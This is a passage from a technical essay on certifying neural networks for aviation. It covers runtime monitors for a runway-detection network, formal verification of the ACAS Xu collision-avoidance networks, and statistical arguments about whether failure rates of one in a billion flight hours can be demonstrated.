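Developers can also add a monitor that checks the network's inputs or internal calculations for signs of trouble. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) sort these monitors into three kinds and build one of each for a network that finds the runway in landing images.

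| Monitor | What it checks | What can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | The aircraft's position and attitude against the stated operational design domain | Fog or a blurred lens, if no sensor reports them |
| Unfamiliar images | Whether the image resembles the training images | Ordinary-looking images that the network gets wrong |
| Network behaviour | Whether the network's internal values resemble those behind its correct answers | Wrong answers that produce the usual internal values |

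Their simple detector of unfamiliar images measures the brightness, saturation, amount of edges and entropy (roughly, the variety of pixel values) of each image, and rejects the image if any of the four is extreme compared with the training set. If each threshold cuts off the most extreme 1 per cent of training images, the four together could reject up to 4 per cent of ordinary images. At that rate, a camera that takes six pictures a second would produce a false alarm every few seconds, unless the system waited for several rejections in a row.

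Unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to error. Networks often handle unfamiliar images correctly and get some familiar ones wrong, so a detector can separate new images from old ones very well and still miss most of the network's mistakes. Dario and colleagues therefore score their monitors against those mistakes. They call an image dangerous if the network misses the runway or reports one that is not there. They then measure the proportion of dangerous images the monitor lets through and the proportion of safe images it wrongly rejects. The multiplication uses the first proportion.

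The tests used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training, and 15 damaged versions of each image, with fog, blur, noise and other faults, for a total of 33,180 damaged images. The damage did not alter the recorded position and attitude, so the monitor of operating conditions could not detect it. Even if all the damaged images had fooled the network and a monitor had caught them all, the result would support a miss rate of only about 9 × 10⁻⁵, nine times the one in 100,000 in the example. The evidence would be weaker than that, since the images are variations on the same few thousand scenes. A test of this size can reveal a poor monitor but cannot show that a monitor is good enough to reduce a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁹.

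### Measuring joint failures

Measuring how often a particular monitor fails to react when its network is dangerously wrong would settle the dispute. To support a miss rate of one in 100,000 with 95 per cent confidence, a developer would need about 300,000 independent network errors, all caught by the monitor. If the network errs once in 10,000 hours, collecting them would take three billion flight hours. Flying the complete system for that long without an undetected error would support 10⁻⁹ per hour directly, so dividing it into network and monitor does not reduce the testing needed if the evidence has to come from natural errors. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about separately written programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They found that experiments cannot justify assuming that the programs fail independently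 at such extreme reliabilities, and that the arguments for assuming it without experimental evidence are too weak.

Developers can produce errors much faster by deliberately training networks badly, as Cofer's team did, or by adding fog and blur to images. The count then depends on how closely these artificial errors resemble those that will occur in service. A badly trained network may make errors that any monitor would notice, while a well-trained one may make rare errors that are small, steady and plausible. Searching simulated flights for the errors of the network that will fly, and recording what the monitor did each time, would be more convincing. The result would hold only for that network, because retraining can change which images it gets wrong. A developer who relies on a measured β therefore has to measure it again after each update, and loses much of the freedom to upgrade that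 makes run-time assurance attractive.

Small tests are still worth doing because they can rule out a design early. If the monitor misses three of the first 300 errors, the shared fraction is probably around one in a hundred, and the design is far from its target. If it misses none, the developer can claim a miss rate below about one in a hundred. For a network that makes 10⁻⁴ errors per hour, that would reduce undetected errors to about 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is enough for a major failure condition but not for a hazardous or catastrophic one.

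Designers can also address the shared causes of failure directly. Knight and Leveson noted that hardware engineers look for common causes and change the design to remove them, rather than trusting separate designs to differ by luck. For a camera-based neural network, that would mean a monitor with its own power supply and sensors that do not depend on light, such as GPS or a radio landing aid.

### Functions without a conventional backup

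Run-time assurance suits tasks in which an answer is much easier to check than to find. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a later demonstration of this approach, in which a network planned manoeuvres to avoid another aircraft. The other aircraft broadcast its position by radio, so conventional software could predict both flight paths, check whether the network's plan kept them far enough apart, and choose a conventional planner's route if it did not. The tests again included a deliberately defective network.

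Camera tasks seldom offer such a check. Cima and colleagues made this point about the traffic detector, and Dario and colleagues see no straightforward alternative to neural networks for complex vision tasks. Cofer warned in a 2020 presentation that engineers may be unable to define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network they protect.

A landing in haze at an airport without radio landing aids shows the difficulty. If satellite navigation is accurate enough to detect a five-metre error in the network's position estimate, the aircraft could steer by it and would hardly need the network. If it is accurate only to twenty metres, it can detect that the network has chosen the wrong runway, but not that the aircraft is about to touch down with one wheel on the grass. A coarse monitor still removes the largest errors, but the smaller ones remain in the network's share of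 the budget.

An aircraft also needs a safe fallback once the monitor has detected an error. Knight and Leveson give the example of the Airbus A310, in which two separately written programs controlled the flaps and slats (movable surfaces on the wings). If their results differed by too much, the system disconnected itself, and the crew could land without it. On approach, an aircraft can usually climb away and try again, and at taxiing speed it can stop. If it brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared from 20 knots while pointing three degrees off the centreline, it stops in 21 metres and drifts about one metre sideways.

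From 100 knots, the same aircraft needs about 530 metres to stop and, if nothing corrects its heading, drifts nearly 28 metres, which takes it off the side of a 45-metre runway. Braking is therefore not an adequate backup during the fast part of the landing roll, because the aircraft still needs steering. If there is no other guidance and nobody on board can see the runway, the network has to meet the catastrophic target alone during those seconds, and an error by the network could count as the kind of single failure that the rule forbids.

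## The view that safety properties should be proved

Where a network has no backup, as in the fast part of the landing roll, its developers could try to prove that it never makes the dangerous error. A proof covers every input in a stated region, including inputs that nobody would think to test. The network's failure probability in that region is then zero, so nobody needs to know how often the aircraft will meet each input.

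Researchers have worked out this approach mainly on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu directs a drone to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close. Its designers divided all possible encounters into a grid and used an optimisation method called dynamic programming to score each manoeuvre at every grid point. In flight, the system looks up the nearest grid point and picks the manoeuvre with the best score.

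Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that the table was too large for existing avionics. The full version took up hundreds of gigabytes. The designers dropped grid points where the scores changed smoothly, which shrank it by a factor of 180, but the remaining 120 million points, with five scores each, still needed over 2 gigabytes. Existing avionics could hold perhaps 120 megabytes, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes picked a different manoeuvre from the table at more than 6 per cent of the points. A neural network trained to reproduce the scores needed only 2.4 megabytes.

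Seven variables describe an encounter: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading relative to the drone's, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the system's previous advice. The system scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. To make the calculation faster, the developers later trained 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time variable. Each network takes the other five variables as inputs and has six layers of 50 units and about 13,000 weights.

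### Checking one property

Because the inputs are physical quantities, an engineer can state in ordinary words what such a network should do. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) listed ten properties of this kind in *Reluplex*. One is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the drone. They defined this situation exactly by giving a range for each input. The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, its heading is almost exactly opposite to the drone's, and both aircraft are flying faster than about 570 knots.

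Their program, also called Reluplex, searches for an input in that region that breaks the property. Each unit is either "on", passing its total along, or "off", replacing a negative total with zero. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network reduces to linear formulas, and a standard technique, the simplex method, can determine whether any input in the region breaks the property.

Take a tiny network with one input x, two hidden units and the output

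y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x),

and ask whether y can exceed 1 when x lies between −1 and 1. If only the first unit is on, y equals x, which is at most 1. If only the second is on, y equals −x, which is also at most 1. The two units can be on together, or off together, only when x is 0, and then y is 0. Four cases settle the question for infinitely many inputs.

An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units, each either on or off, and so about 10⁹⁰ combinations of states. Reluplex avoids checking most of them. It temporarily allows a unit's output not to match its input, repairs the mismatches one by one, and splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case for a unit only after repairing that unit five times. It also keeps narrowing the range of values each unit can take, which often settles the unit's state without a split. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete,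 so no known method is fast on every network.

The table gives their results for six of the ten properties. The time covers only the networks for which Reluplex reached an answer.

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scored advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
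| Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| Intruder ahead, flying the same way but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 3.5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| Large vertical separation after a "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

Reluplex also proved the other four properties, each for a single network.

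The 35 violations in the second row turned out to be acceptable. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, so the property was stricter than necessary. The violation in the last row was a real discrepancy with the original table, and Katz and colleagues planned to correct it by retraining.

A proved property can also matter less than it appears to. In the head-on case, the two aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach at more than 1,900 feet per second. If they are at the same height, they meet in under a second, and a strong turn begun then would move the drone sideways by only about 20 feet. The proof shows that the network behaves sensibly in this case, but that would not prevent the collision.

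### Faster verifiers

Verification programs have improved a great deal since 2017. Most of the leading ones calculate limits on the network's output for a whole range of inputs at once. For the tiny network above, with x between −1 and 1, each unit gives at most 1, so the first estimate is that y is at most 2, which is too loose to prove the property. If the program splits the range at zero, one unit is off throughout each half and the limit drops to 1. Graphics processors can work on thousands of such pieces in parallel.

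*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how thirteen programs did on common tasks in July 2026. The ACAS Xu set had 186 tasks, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three programs solved all of them, proving the property in 139 and finding a violation in 47. One of the three, PyRAT, needed less than three seconds for each of the first 42. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94 per cent of the competition's main set of 3,373 tasks, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, was close behind. Vibecheck's developers had the coding agent Claude Code write it in two months.

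Verifiers can have bugs, like any other program. Eight of the thirteen gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as wrong or as lacking a valid example of the violation, and even the winner gave one. Anyone can check a reported violation by running the network on the offending input, but a claim that no violation exists is much harder to check. The organisers therefore want verifiers eventually to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

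### When the aircraft moves

Each of these properties concerns one calculation by one network. In flight, the system gives new advice every second, the drone turns, and the encounter changes. A safety case therefore needs closed-loop verification, which is a proof about the networks and the aircraft's motion together.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to produce one. They made the problem as easy as they could for the system, with perfect sensors, a drone that follows advice instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They then worked backwards:

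1. They took every situation in which the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other at the same height, and divided these into about 1.3 million small groups.
2. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. They ran the networks on those earlier states and kept the ones in which the system would have given the advice that led to the near-collision.
4. They repeated this until no earlier states remained, which would prove the group safe, or until the aircraft were more than ten nautical miles apart, where an encounter begins.

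The analysis rounded positions, speeds and headings before running the networks, to keep the number of states finite. The search usually found a near-collision in less than a minute, and the original system failed in the same encounters without rounding. In one of them, the drone was already moving out of the path of an aircraft behind it when the system turned it back into that path.

Random simulation could easily have missed some of these cases. Bak and Tran ran a hundred batches of random encounters, each of 1.5 million, the number used to evaluate the original system. With the aircraft at the same height, each batch contained about 17 near-collisions. When the height difference shrank during the encounter, all hundred batches together contained only seven. The random near-collisions at equal height all involved intruders faster than about 550 knots, while the backward search found one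 with an intruder at 231 knots.

The same method can prove safety. With the drone's speed limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe in 32 minutes. The result is narrow because 1,000 feet per second is about 590 knots, faster than airliners cruise. They also checked for near-collisions only once a second, and two aircraft meeting head-on at such speeds can cross the danger zone in less than half a second. They note that the method could cover the moments in between by enlarging the sets of states. In an earlier study of a simpler system, a proof at two fixed speeds took 227 processor hours, and the method could allow for sensor errors and pilot delay.

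### Comparison with the original table

Some of the near-collisions may not be caused by the networks. In one of them, a slow drone begins to turn only when a fast intruder comes within range, and by then it is too late. Bak and Tran suggest a longer range. Running the same encounters with the table would show which near-collisions the compression introduced.

The table also gives developers a reference answer for every grid point, which few neural networks have. They can run the networks on all 120 million points and list every disagreement. Julian and colleagues trained their network with a loss that penalised errors more heavily when they could change the chosen advisory. The network matched the table's turning advisories at 90 to 94 per cent of the relevant points, compared with 72 to 74 per cent for a network trained with ordinary squared error. The remaining disagreements are not necessarily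 mistakes, because in simulations the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, partly by smoothing the jumps between grid points. A developer would still have to examine the disagreements, and a verifier could extend the comparison to the spaces between the points.

### Rounding errors

Most verifiers treat a network as a formula over real numbers, but a computer rounds the result after nearly every operation. Two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get slightly different totals. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) took images for which a verifier had proved that no small change could alter the network's answer, and searched for such a change anyway. They succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, including some in each of the five implementations they tried. They had deliberately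 chosen images at the edge of what the verifier could prove, so the figure does not show how often ordinary proofs fail. Katz and colleagues had already acknowledged that Reluplex's own rounding left its results without a strict guarantee.

Jia and Rinard warn that proving a slightly stronger property than necessary protects against rounding errors only if someone has also shown that the errors cannot exceed the margin. The size of the errors depends on the exact software and processor. They recommend either a verifier that always rounds in the cautious direction or a network whose values are rounded to steps coarse enough that the verifier and the aircraft's computer get identical results. The proof has to apply to the version of the network that flies, which fits EASA's demand that developers document every conversion of the trained network.

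Rounding the inputs, as Bak and Tran did, is another option. It reduces the possible inputs to a large table, and developers can learn the network's exact outputs by running the real program on every entry. With the coarsest grid that Bak and Tran used, all 45 networks together would need roughly 66 billion runs, which would take about ten days on a computer that does a billion multiplications a second. Bak and Tran suggest that this could appeal to certification authorities because it works for a network of any size or design, provided it has few input variables.

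### No formal definition of a runway

A camera network has far too many possible inputs to check one by one. Even a greyscale image of 8 × 16 pixels, the size in the GE study, has about 10³⁰⁸ possible versions if each pixel can take 256 values. The more basic difficulty is to say what the proof should show. To prove that a network reports a runway whenever there is one in the image, someone would first have to define, as conditions on pixel values, all the images that contain a runway, including those in haze, at dusk or under patches of snow. That definition could itself be used to detect runways, so there would be little need for the network.

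Verification researchers prove substitute properties, most commonly that no small change to the pixels of an image labelled by a person alters the network's answer. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of this kind for an image classifier with 138 million weights, so size alone is no longer a barrier. But each proof covers only one image and its close neighbours. One of the competition's smaller networks, trained to make such proofs easier, classified 83.5 per cent of its test images correctly, and a verifier could prove that the answer was both correct and stable for 66.0 per cent. That second figure was measured on a sample, so it has the same limits as any other test result.

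Small pixel changes also differ from what happens to a real camera. Another set of tasks involves checking whether an object classifier gives the same answer when the camera moves, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

A more ambitious substitute is a second network that imitates the camera. It produces an image from a few numbers, such as an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway and two more for variations in the scene. The verifier treats this generator and the steering network as one network with four inputs, so an engineer can again state a property over the inputs. Nine programs solved all 60 competition tasks built from such a pair. The proofs cover every image the generator can produce, so they do not cover a strip of snow if it cannot produce one. Whether it can produce everything the real camera will see is again a question about data.

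### Where a proof enters the safety assessment

A safety assessment adds up the probabilities of the causes of a failure condition. A closed-loop proof removes the network's errors inside the proved region from that sum, but other causes remain:

dangerous advice per hour ≤ r₁ + r₂ + r₃,

where r₁ is the rate at which the system gives advice outside the proved region, r₂ the rate at which the sensors err by more than the proof allows, and r₃ the rate of faults in the computer.

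Engineers already know how to estimate r₂ and r₃. If the proof allows for distance errors of up to 200 feet, and the sensor exceeds that once in ten million hours, then r₂ is 10⁻⁷. For a catastrophic condition, the designer would need a second, independent sensor. For ACAS Xu, r₁ is also manageable, because ordinary software can check whether a few measured numbers are within stated limits and withdraw the advice if they are not. Withdrawing the advice turns a possible undetected error into a known loss of the function. This check is much easier than deciding whether an image resembles the training data.

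The chance that the proof is wrong, because of a bug in the verifier or a badly chosen property, does not belong in the sum. Such a flaw is a design error, and manufacturers would have to address it through development assurance, as they do for other software. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, already allows developers of conventional software to use proofs in place of some tests. A proved property fits this approach to software better than a measured error rate does, because a program either has the property or lacks it.

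That strictness is also a weakness, because a single unsafe encounter defeats a proof, while the certification scheme allows failures that are rare enough. In Bak and Tran's simulations of aircraft at equal height, about one random encounter in 90,000 ended in a near-collision. If a drone had one such encounter every thousand flight hours, near-collisions would occur at a rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Real traffic would give a different figure, because the simulations treated all speeds as equally likely, and a drone rarely meets an aircraft flying at 590 knots.

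Proof can be combined with probability estimates. A verifier could prove the system safe everywhere except in a mapped set of encounters, such as those with a slow drone and a very fast intruder. The analyst would then need only the probability of those encounters, which would come from traffic records rather than tests of the network. If a drone has a conflict with another aircraft once in a thousand hours, and one conflict in ten thousand falls in the mapped set, the system's advice can lead to a near-collision at most once in ten million hours.

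## The view that one failure in a billion hours cannot be demonstrated

No proof yet covers everything a real camera will see, so the developers of a neural network that processes camera images have to rely on tests and flying experience. Two papers from 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that no practicable amount of either can show a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Both papers are about ordinary programs, but their argument considers only whether a program fails, not how it works, so it applies equally to a neural network.

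### The zero-failure rule

The best result a test can produce is no failures at all. If a system fails at a constant rate r per hour, its chance of running for T hours without a failure is e^(−rT). A developer who wants to claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below r must test for long enough that a system with a rate of r or worse would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing:

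e^(−rT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r.

The table applies this rule to a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, or three million hours between them.

| Target rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet to fly them |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (major) | 300,000 | About five weeks |
| 10⁻⁷ (hazardous) | 30 million | 10 years |
| 10⁻⁹ (catastrophic) | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

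A single failure during the test raises the required test time from 3/r to about 4.7/r hours. A system whose true failure rate is exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour has only a 5 per cent chance of completing three billion hours without a failure, and a system with a tenth of that rate still fails the test about a quarter of the time.

Even 95 per cent confidence that a system meets the target can leave its average failure rate well above that target. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues observe in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* that engineers can rarely be certain of a safety claim. Suppose an assessor is 95 per cent sure that a system's failure rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour but thinks it would otherwise be 10⁻⁷. The average rate is then about 6 × 10⁻⁹, six times the target, and most of it comes from the 5 per cent chance of the higher rate.

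The rule also applies to separate trials, where about 3/p trials without a failure support a failure probability below p. Paul and colleagues had 26,396 test images for their runway alignment network. Even if every image had counted as a success, the test would support a failure probability of only about one in 9,000 per image. Supporting 10⁻⁹ per image would take three billion images, or 95 years of continuous recording at the simulator's rate of one image per second.

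Even one in 9,000 is optimistic, because the rule assumes independent trials. Two images taken a second apart on the same runway show nearly the same scene, so the second adds little evidence. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a cautious assessor who allows for this dependence can eventually become less confident as failure-free runs accumulate, if the other evidence for the system is weak. This can happen because a long clean run is also consistent with a system that is not quite good enough.

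### Attempts to shorten the test

Butler and Finelli calculated the average wait for the first failure of a system that just meets its requirement, instead of using the zero-failure rule. Their example system has a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour and gives a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours.

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
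|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure is also too few for a reliable conclusion. Butler and Finelli calculated that a test would have to run until the third failure to distinguish this system from one that fails ten times as often, with a 5 per cent risk of rejecting the good system and about a 1 per cent risk of accepting the bad one. With 10,000 copies running at once, that would take 342 years.

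Correcting each bug as it is found and extrapolating the improvement can also take too long. In the early 1980s, NASA-sponsored researchers recorded how six programs improved as testers removed their bugs. The failure probability of one program fell from 0.98 per input after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to these figures and found that the program would meet their requirement after 23 corrections if the trend continued. But the later bugs would be so rare that finding the twenty-third alone would take about 340,000 years.

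Littlewood and Strigini report the same diminishing returns in the testing of a command and control system. By the 40th failure, the total test time was 22 times the mean time to failure estimated at that point, and by the 130th it was 70 times. Testing finds the frequent errors first and leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Correcting a program or retraining a network can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to be confident that it has not is to run the new version for a long time again.

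Running the software faster than real time is more promising. Butler and Finelli saw little scope for this in flight control, where a computer handles ten or more inputs a second and checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. Computing power is now a much smaller obstacle. A million simulated copies of a frozen network, each running at normal speed, would complete three billion hours in about four months. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that the self-driving car company Waymo had by then driven more than 20 million miles on real roads and over 10 billion in simulation.

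Testing in simulation measures the failure rate in the simulated world. To support a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour in the real world, the simulator would have to include every situation that causes a failure even once in a billion hours, and produce each about as often as it really occurs. Its designers could check this only against flight records, which cover too few hours to confirm it. Other ways to estimate unobserved failures, and bounds that use the training data, also depend on assumptions.

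Redundancy does not shorten the test either, because joint failures are too rare to observe. In an example from Butler and Finelli, two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times more often than if their failures were independent. Engineers testing the pair for 100 years would most likely see no joint failure.

### What a clean record predicts

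Littlewood and Strigini put the question differently. Given that a system has run for t₀ hours without a failure, how long is it likely to continue? They used Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a probability distribution over the unknown failure rate, called the prior, and updates it with the test results. To represent an assessor with no relevant knowledge, they gave every rate equal weight. After t₀ failure-free hours, the chance of surviving another t hours is then

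t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and about one chance in a thousand of lasting another million. An assessor could give a system an even chance of lasting another billion hours only after watching it run for a billion without a failure.

They recognised that real assessors know something about how developers built the system, so they also calculated what an assessor would have to believe before the test to accept the claim after it. In their example, the system must have a 50 per cent chance of running for a million hours, and the test lasts 1,000 hours. One prior that leads to this conclusion already gives the system a 45.8 per cent chance of lasting a million hours, and another gives it 49.9 per cent. Almost all the assessor's confidence therefore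 has to come from something other than the test.

### Combining tests with earlier evidence

Strigini and colleagues at City, University of London, later developed a method for using such earlier evidence cautiously. A standard Bayesian calculation requires a complete prior distribution, which few assessors can justify. When no failures have been observed, a prior whose shape was chosen for mathematical convenience can determine the result. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example "I am 90 per cent sure that the failure rate is below ε". The calculation then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least favourable result.

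Zhao and colleagues worked this out for self-driving cars. Let θ be the assessor's confidence, before road testing, that the rate is no higher than the engineering goal ε, and let p be the less demanding rate that the test should support. In the worst case, the rate is exactly ε with probability θ, and otherwise just above p. After n failure-free miles, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p is at least

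θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)).

Setting this equal to the required confidence c and solving for n gives

n = ln[(1 − θ)c / (θ(1 − c))] / (p − ε).

American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per hundred million miles in 2013. By the zero-failure rule, a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it does no worse. A method that also takes account of the assessor's prior belief requires only 69 million miles if the assessor is 90 per cent sure that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. If the assessor is only 10 per cent sure, it requires 476 million miles, more than under the zero-failure rule.

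In the same formula, let p be the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and suppose the developers aimed a hundred times lower, at 10⁻¹¹.

| Confidence before the test that the rate is 10⁻¹¹ or less | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 billion | 1,700 years |
| 50% | 3.0 billion | 990 years |
| 90% | 750 million | 250 years |
| 94% | 190 million | 65 years |
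| 95% | None | None |

In the last row, the assessor needs no test because they had the confidence sought from the start. In the row above, one percentage point of doubt means the assessor needs 65 years of flying. The method shows exactly how much an assessor is relying on earlier evidence, which is an improvement on informal judgement, but it does not provide that evidence.

A single observed failure can also remove an assessor's belief from the calculation. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the lowest chance that a program will handle a given number of future demands, consistent with the assessor's beliefs. If the assessor believes only that the failure probability lies somewhere below a small bound, the worst case places that whole belief at exactly zero. An observed failure rules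 out zero, so the belief no longer has any effect. This is likely to happen with a camera network, because its tests nearly always show some errors. An assessor can prevent it by also stating a lower limit on the failure probability, as Zhao and colleagues do.

### Evidence from aircraft in service

An airliner type can collect far more hours in service than any test programme could. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft would fly 90 million hours in 30 years, and a record without a single failure would support a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁸. With 10,000 aircraft, the rate would be about 3 × 10⁻⁹, which is just about within the FAA's factor of three. The largest fleets can therefore come close to demonstrating the target, but only as the aircraft near retirement. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that a system might really be this reliable, but argued that nobody would know until after a great deal of operational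 use, during which passengers bear the risk.

Operators can limit that risk by starting with a small amount of operation. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how much further operation an accident-free record justifies. The assessor states the probability that the system has no dangerous design fault, and conservative Bayesian inference assumes the worst case consistent with that probability. The table shows how high the probability must be for 95 per cent confidence that the next period will also pass without an accident.

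| Next period, as a multiple of past accident-free operation | Confidence needed beforehand that the system has no dangerous fault |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 100 | 95% |

Someone who is 92 per cent sure at the start can approve five more flight hours for each hour already flown. If manufacturers deliver aircraft at a steady rate, the growing fleet uses up those hours faster, so the approval lasts about 1.45 times the calendar time already elapsed.

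This is a sensible way to introduce a new system, but its guarantee is much weaker than the certification target. It allows up to a 5 per cent chance of an accident in the next million hours, whereas a system that met the target of 10⁻⁹ per hour would have a 0.1 per cent chance. To guarantee a 99.9 per cent chance of no accident in another million hours after the first million, the assessor would need to be about 99.6 per cent sure beforehand that the system had no dangerous fault.

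The record also applies to only one version of the system in one environment. Zhao and colleagues consider an updated car whose predecessor has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim about human drivers. If the assessor is certain that the update is no worse, the update needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure, it needs another 19 million miles, and if 80 per cent sure, about 170 million. The last figure is more than the predecessor needed, because the assessor was 90 per cent sure that the predecessor was safe but can judge the update only by comparison. The same calculation applies when a car moves to a new city. An airline that retrains a network every year, or starts flying to airports with different weather, might never build up a long enough record.

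Operators must also record how a system failed, so that a blank display can be distinguished from an undetected erroneous output. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a car's safety monitor that can err by intervening needlessly or by failing to intervene. They show that logs which do not separate the two kinds of error can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

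### Why regulators certify ordinary software anyway

Hand-written flight software cannot pass a test of three billion hours either. Regulators don't require one, and certify the software on evidence of careful development instead. A manufacturer could reasonably object if a regulator required a neural network to pass a test that no program has ever passed.

Littlewood and Strigini thought it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements when engineers otherwise treat risk in numbers. They preferred to design systems so that no program has to be extremely reliable. In the early 1990s, guidance for the British nuclear industry allowed no claim of a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software, so other protection had to provide any further reduction in risk. Butler and Finelli warned that without a major change in design and verification methods, "major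 disasters are almost certain to occur with increasing frequency".

Bishop and colleagues note that aviation accident rates have fallen continuously over the decades in which the industry has reported and analysed its incidents. Better engines, training and air traffic control must explain part of the fall, so it does not measure the software's failure rate. But if level A programs had often failed catastrophically, investigators would have noticed. The methods used to develop these programs evidently work better than anyone could demonstrate in advance. This is the strongest argument for certifying software without a measured failure rate.

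Whether a network can benefit from that experience depends on how similar it is to the software that earned it. Littlewood and Strigini offer a simple calculation for a development method that has succeeded on all n of its previous projects. Starting from no knowledge of the method, the expected chance that it succeeds on the next project is

(n + 1) / (n + 2).

The chance of success is one half with no previous projects and 51 in 52 after 50 successes, which still leaves about 2 per cent doubt about a single new product. The calculation assumes that the new project is of the same kind as the old ones, but Littlewood and Strigini knew of no accepted measure of similarity between software projects. They doubted whether anyone could say how closely an automatic landing system resembles a fly-by-wire one, although both were written by hand. A hand-written program and a trained network differ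 far more. Bishop and colleagues say that machine learning undermines the mature methods of checking conventional software, and the service record mostly reflects experience with those methods.

The difference matters most for the assessor's prior belief. Someone who has reviewed a short, well-tested program might reasonably be 90 per cent sure that it contains no dangerous fault, and conservative Bayesian inference can start from that belief. A developer who has watched a camera network misread test images knows that it makes errors, and can claim only that the dangerous ones are rare, which is what the test was supposed to show. For self-driving cars on public roads, Bishop and colleagues do not expect anyone to have substantial confidence that the system is free of dangerous faults. In their example, the assessor is 80 per cent sure that the accident rate is at most 10⁻⁸ per kilometre,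 and their approximation holds only for an early test period.

Some learned components are closer to ordinary software. Experience with level A software still applies to their conventional parts, such as the program that runs the network. A network with a handful of inputs and a proof of safe behaviour throughout a stated region also gives an assessor a definite basis for confidence before the first flight. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) propose using such verification results as the starting point for conservative Bayesian inference. The narrower proofs available for camera networks give an assessor little reason to be 90 per cent sure of a failure rate of 10⁻¹¹ per hour on real runways.

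## Whether an error per image can become a failure per hour

Tests of a camera network measure errors per image, while certification uses failures per flight hour or per landing. Daedalean's engineers expect to calculate the failure rate from the error rate. The committee drafting ED-324 applies the concept of random failure only to hardware, so it is not obvious where a failure rate for the network would fit. The first disagreement between the two views is therefore whether an hourly rate means anything for a network that processes thousands of closely related images.

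A failure rate is meaningful for the network because some fraction of landings would contain a fatal pattern of errors, but the error rate per image does not determine that fraction. Two networks with the same error rate per image can differ by a factor of millions in how often they cause an accident, depending on whether their errors are scattered or clustered.

### One landing, 600 images

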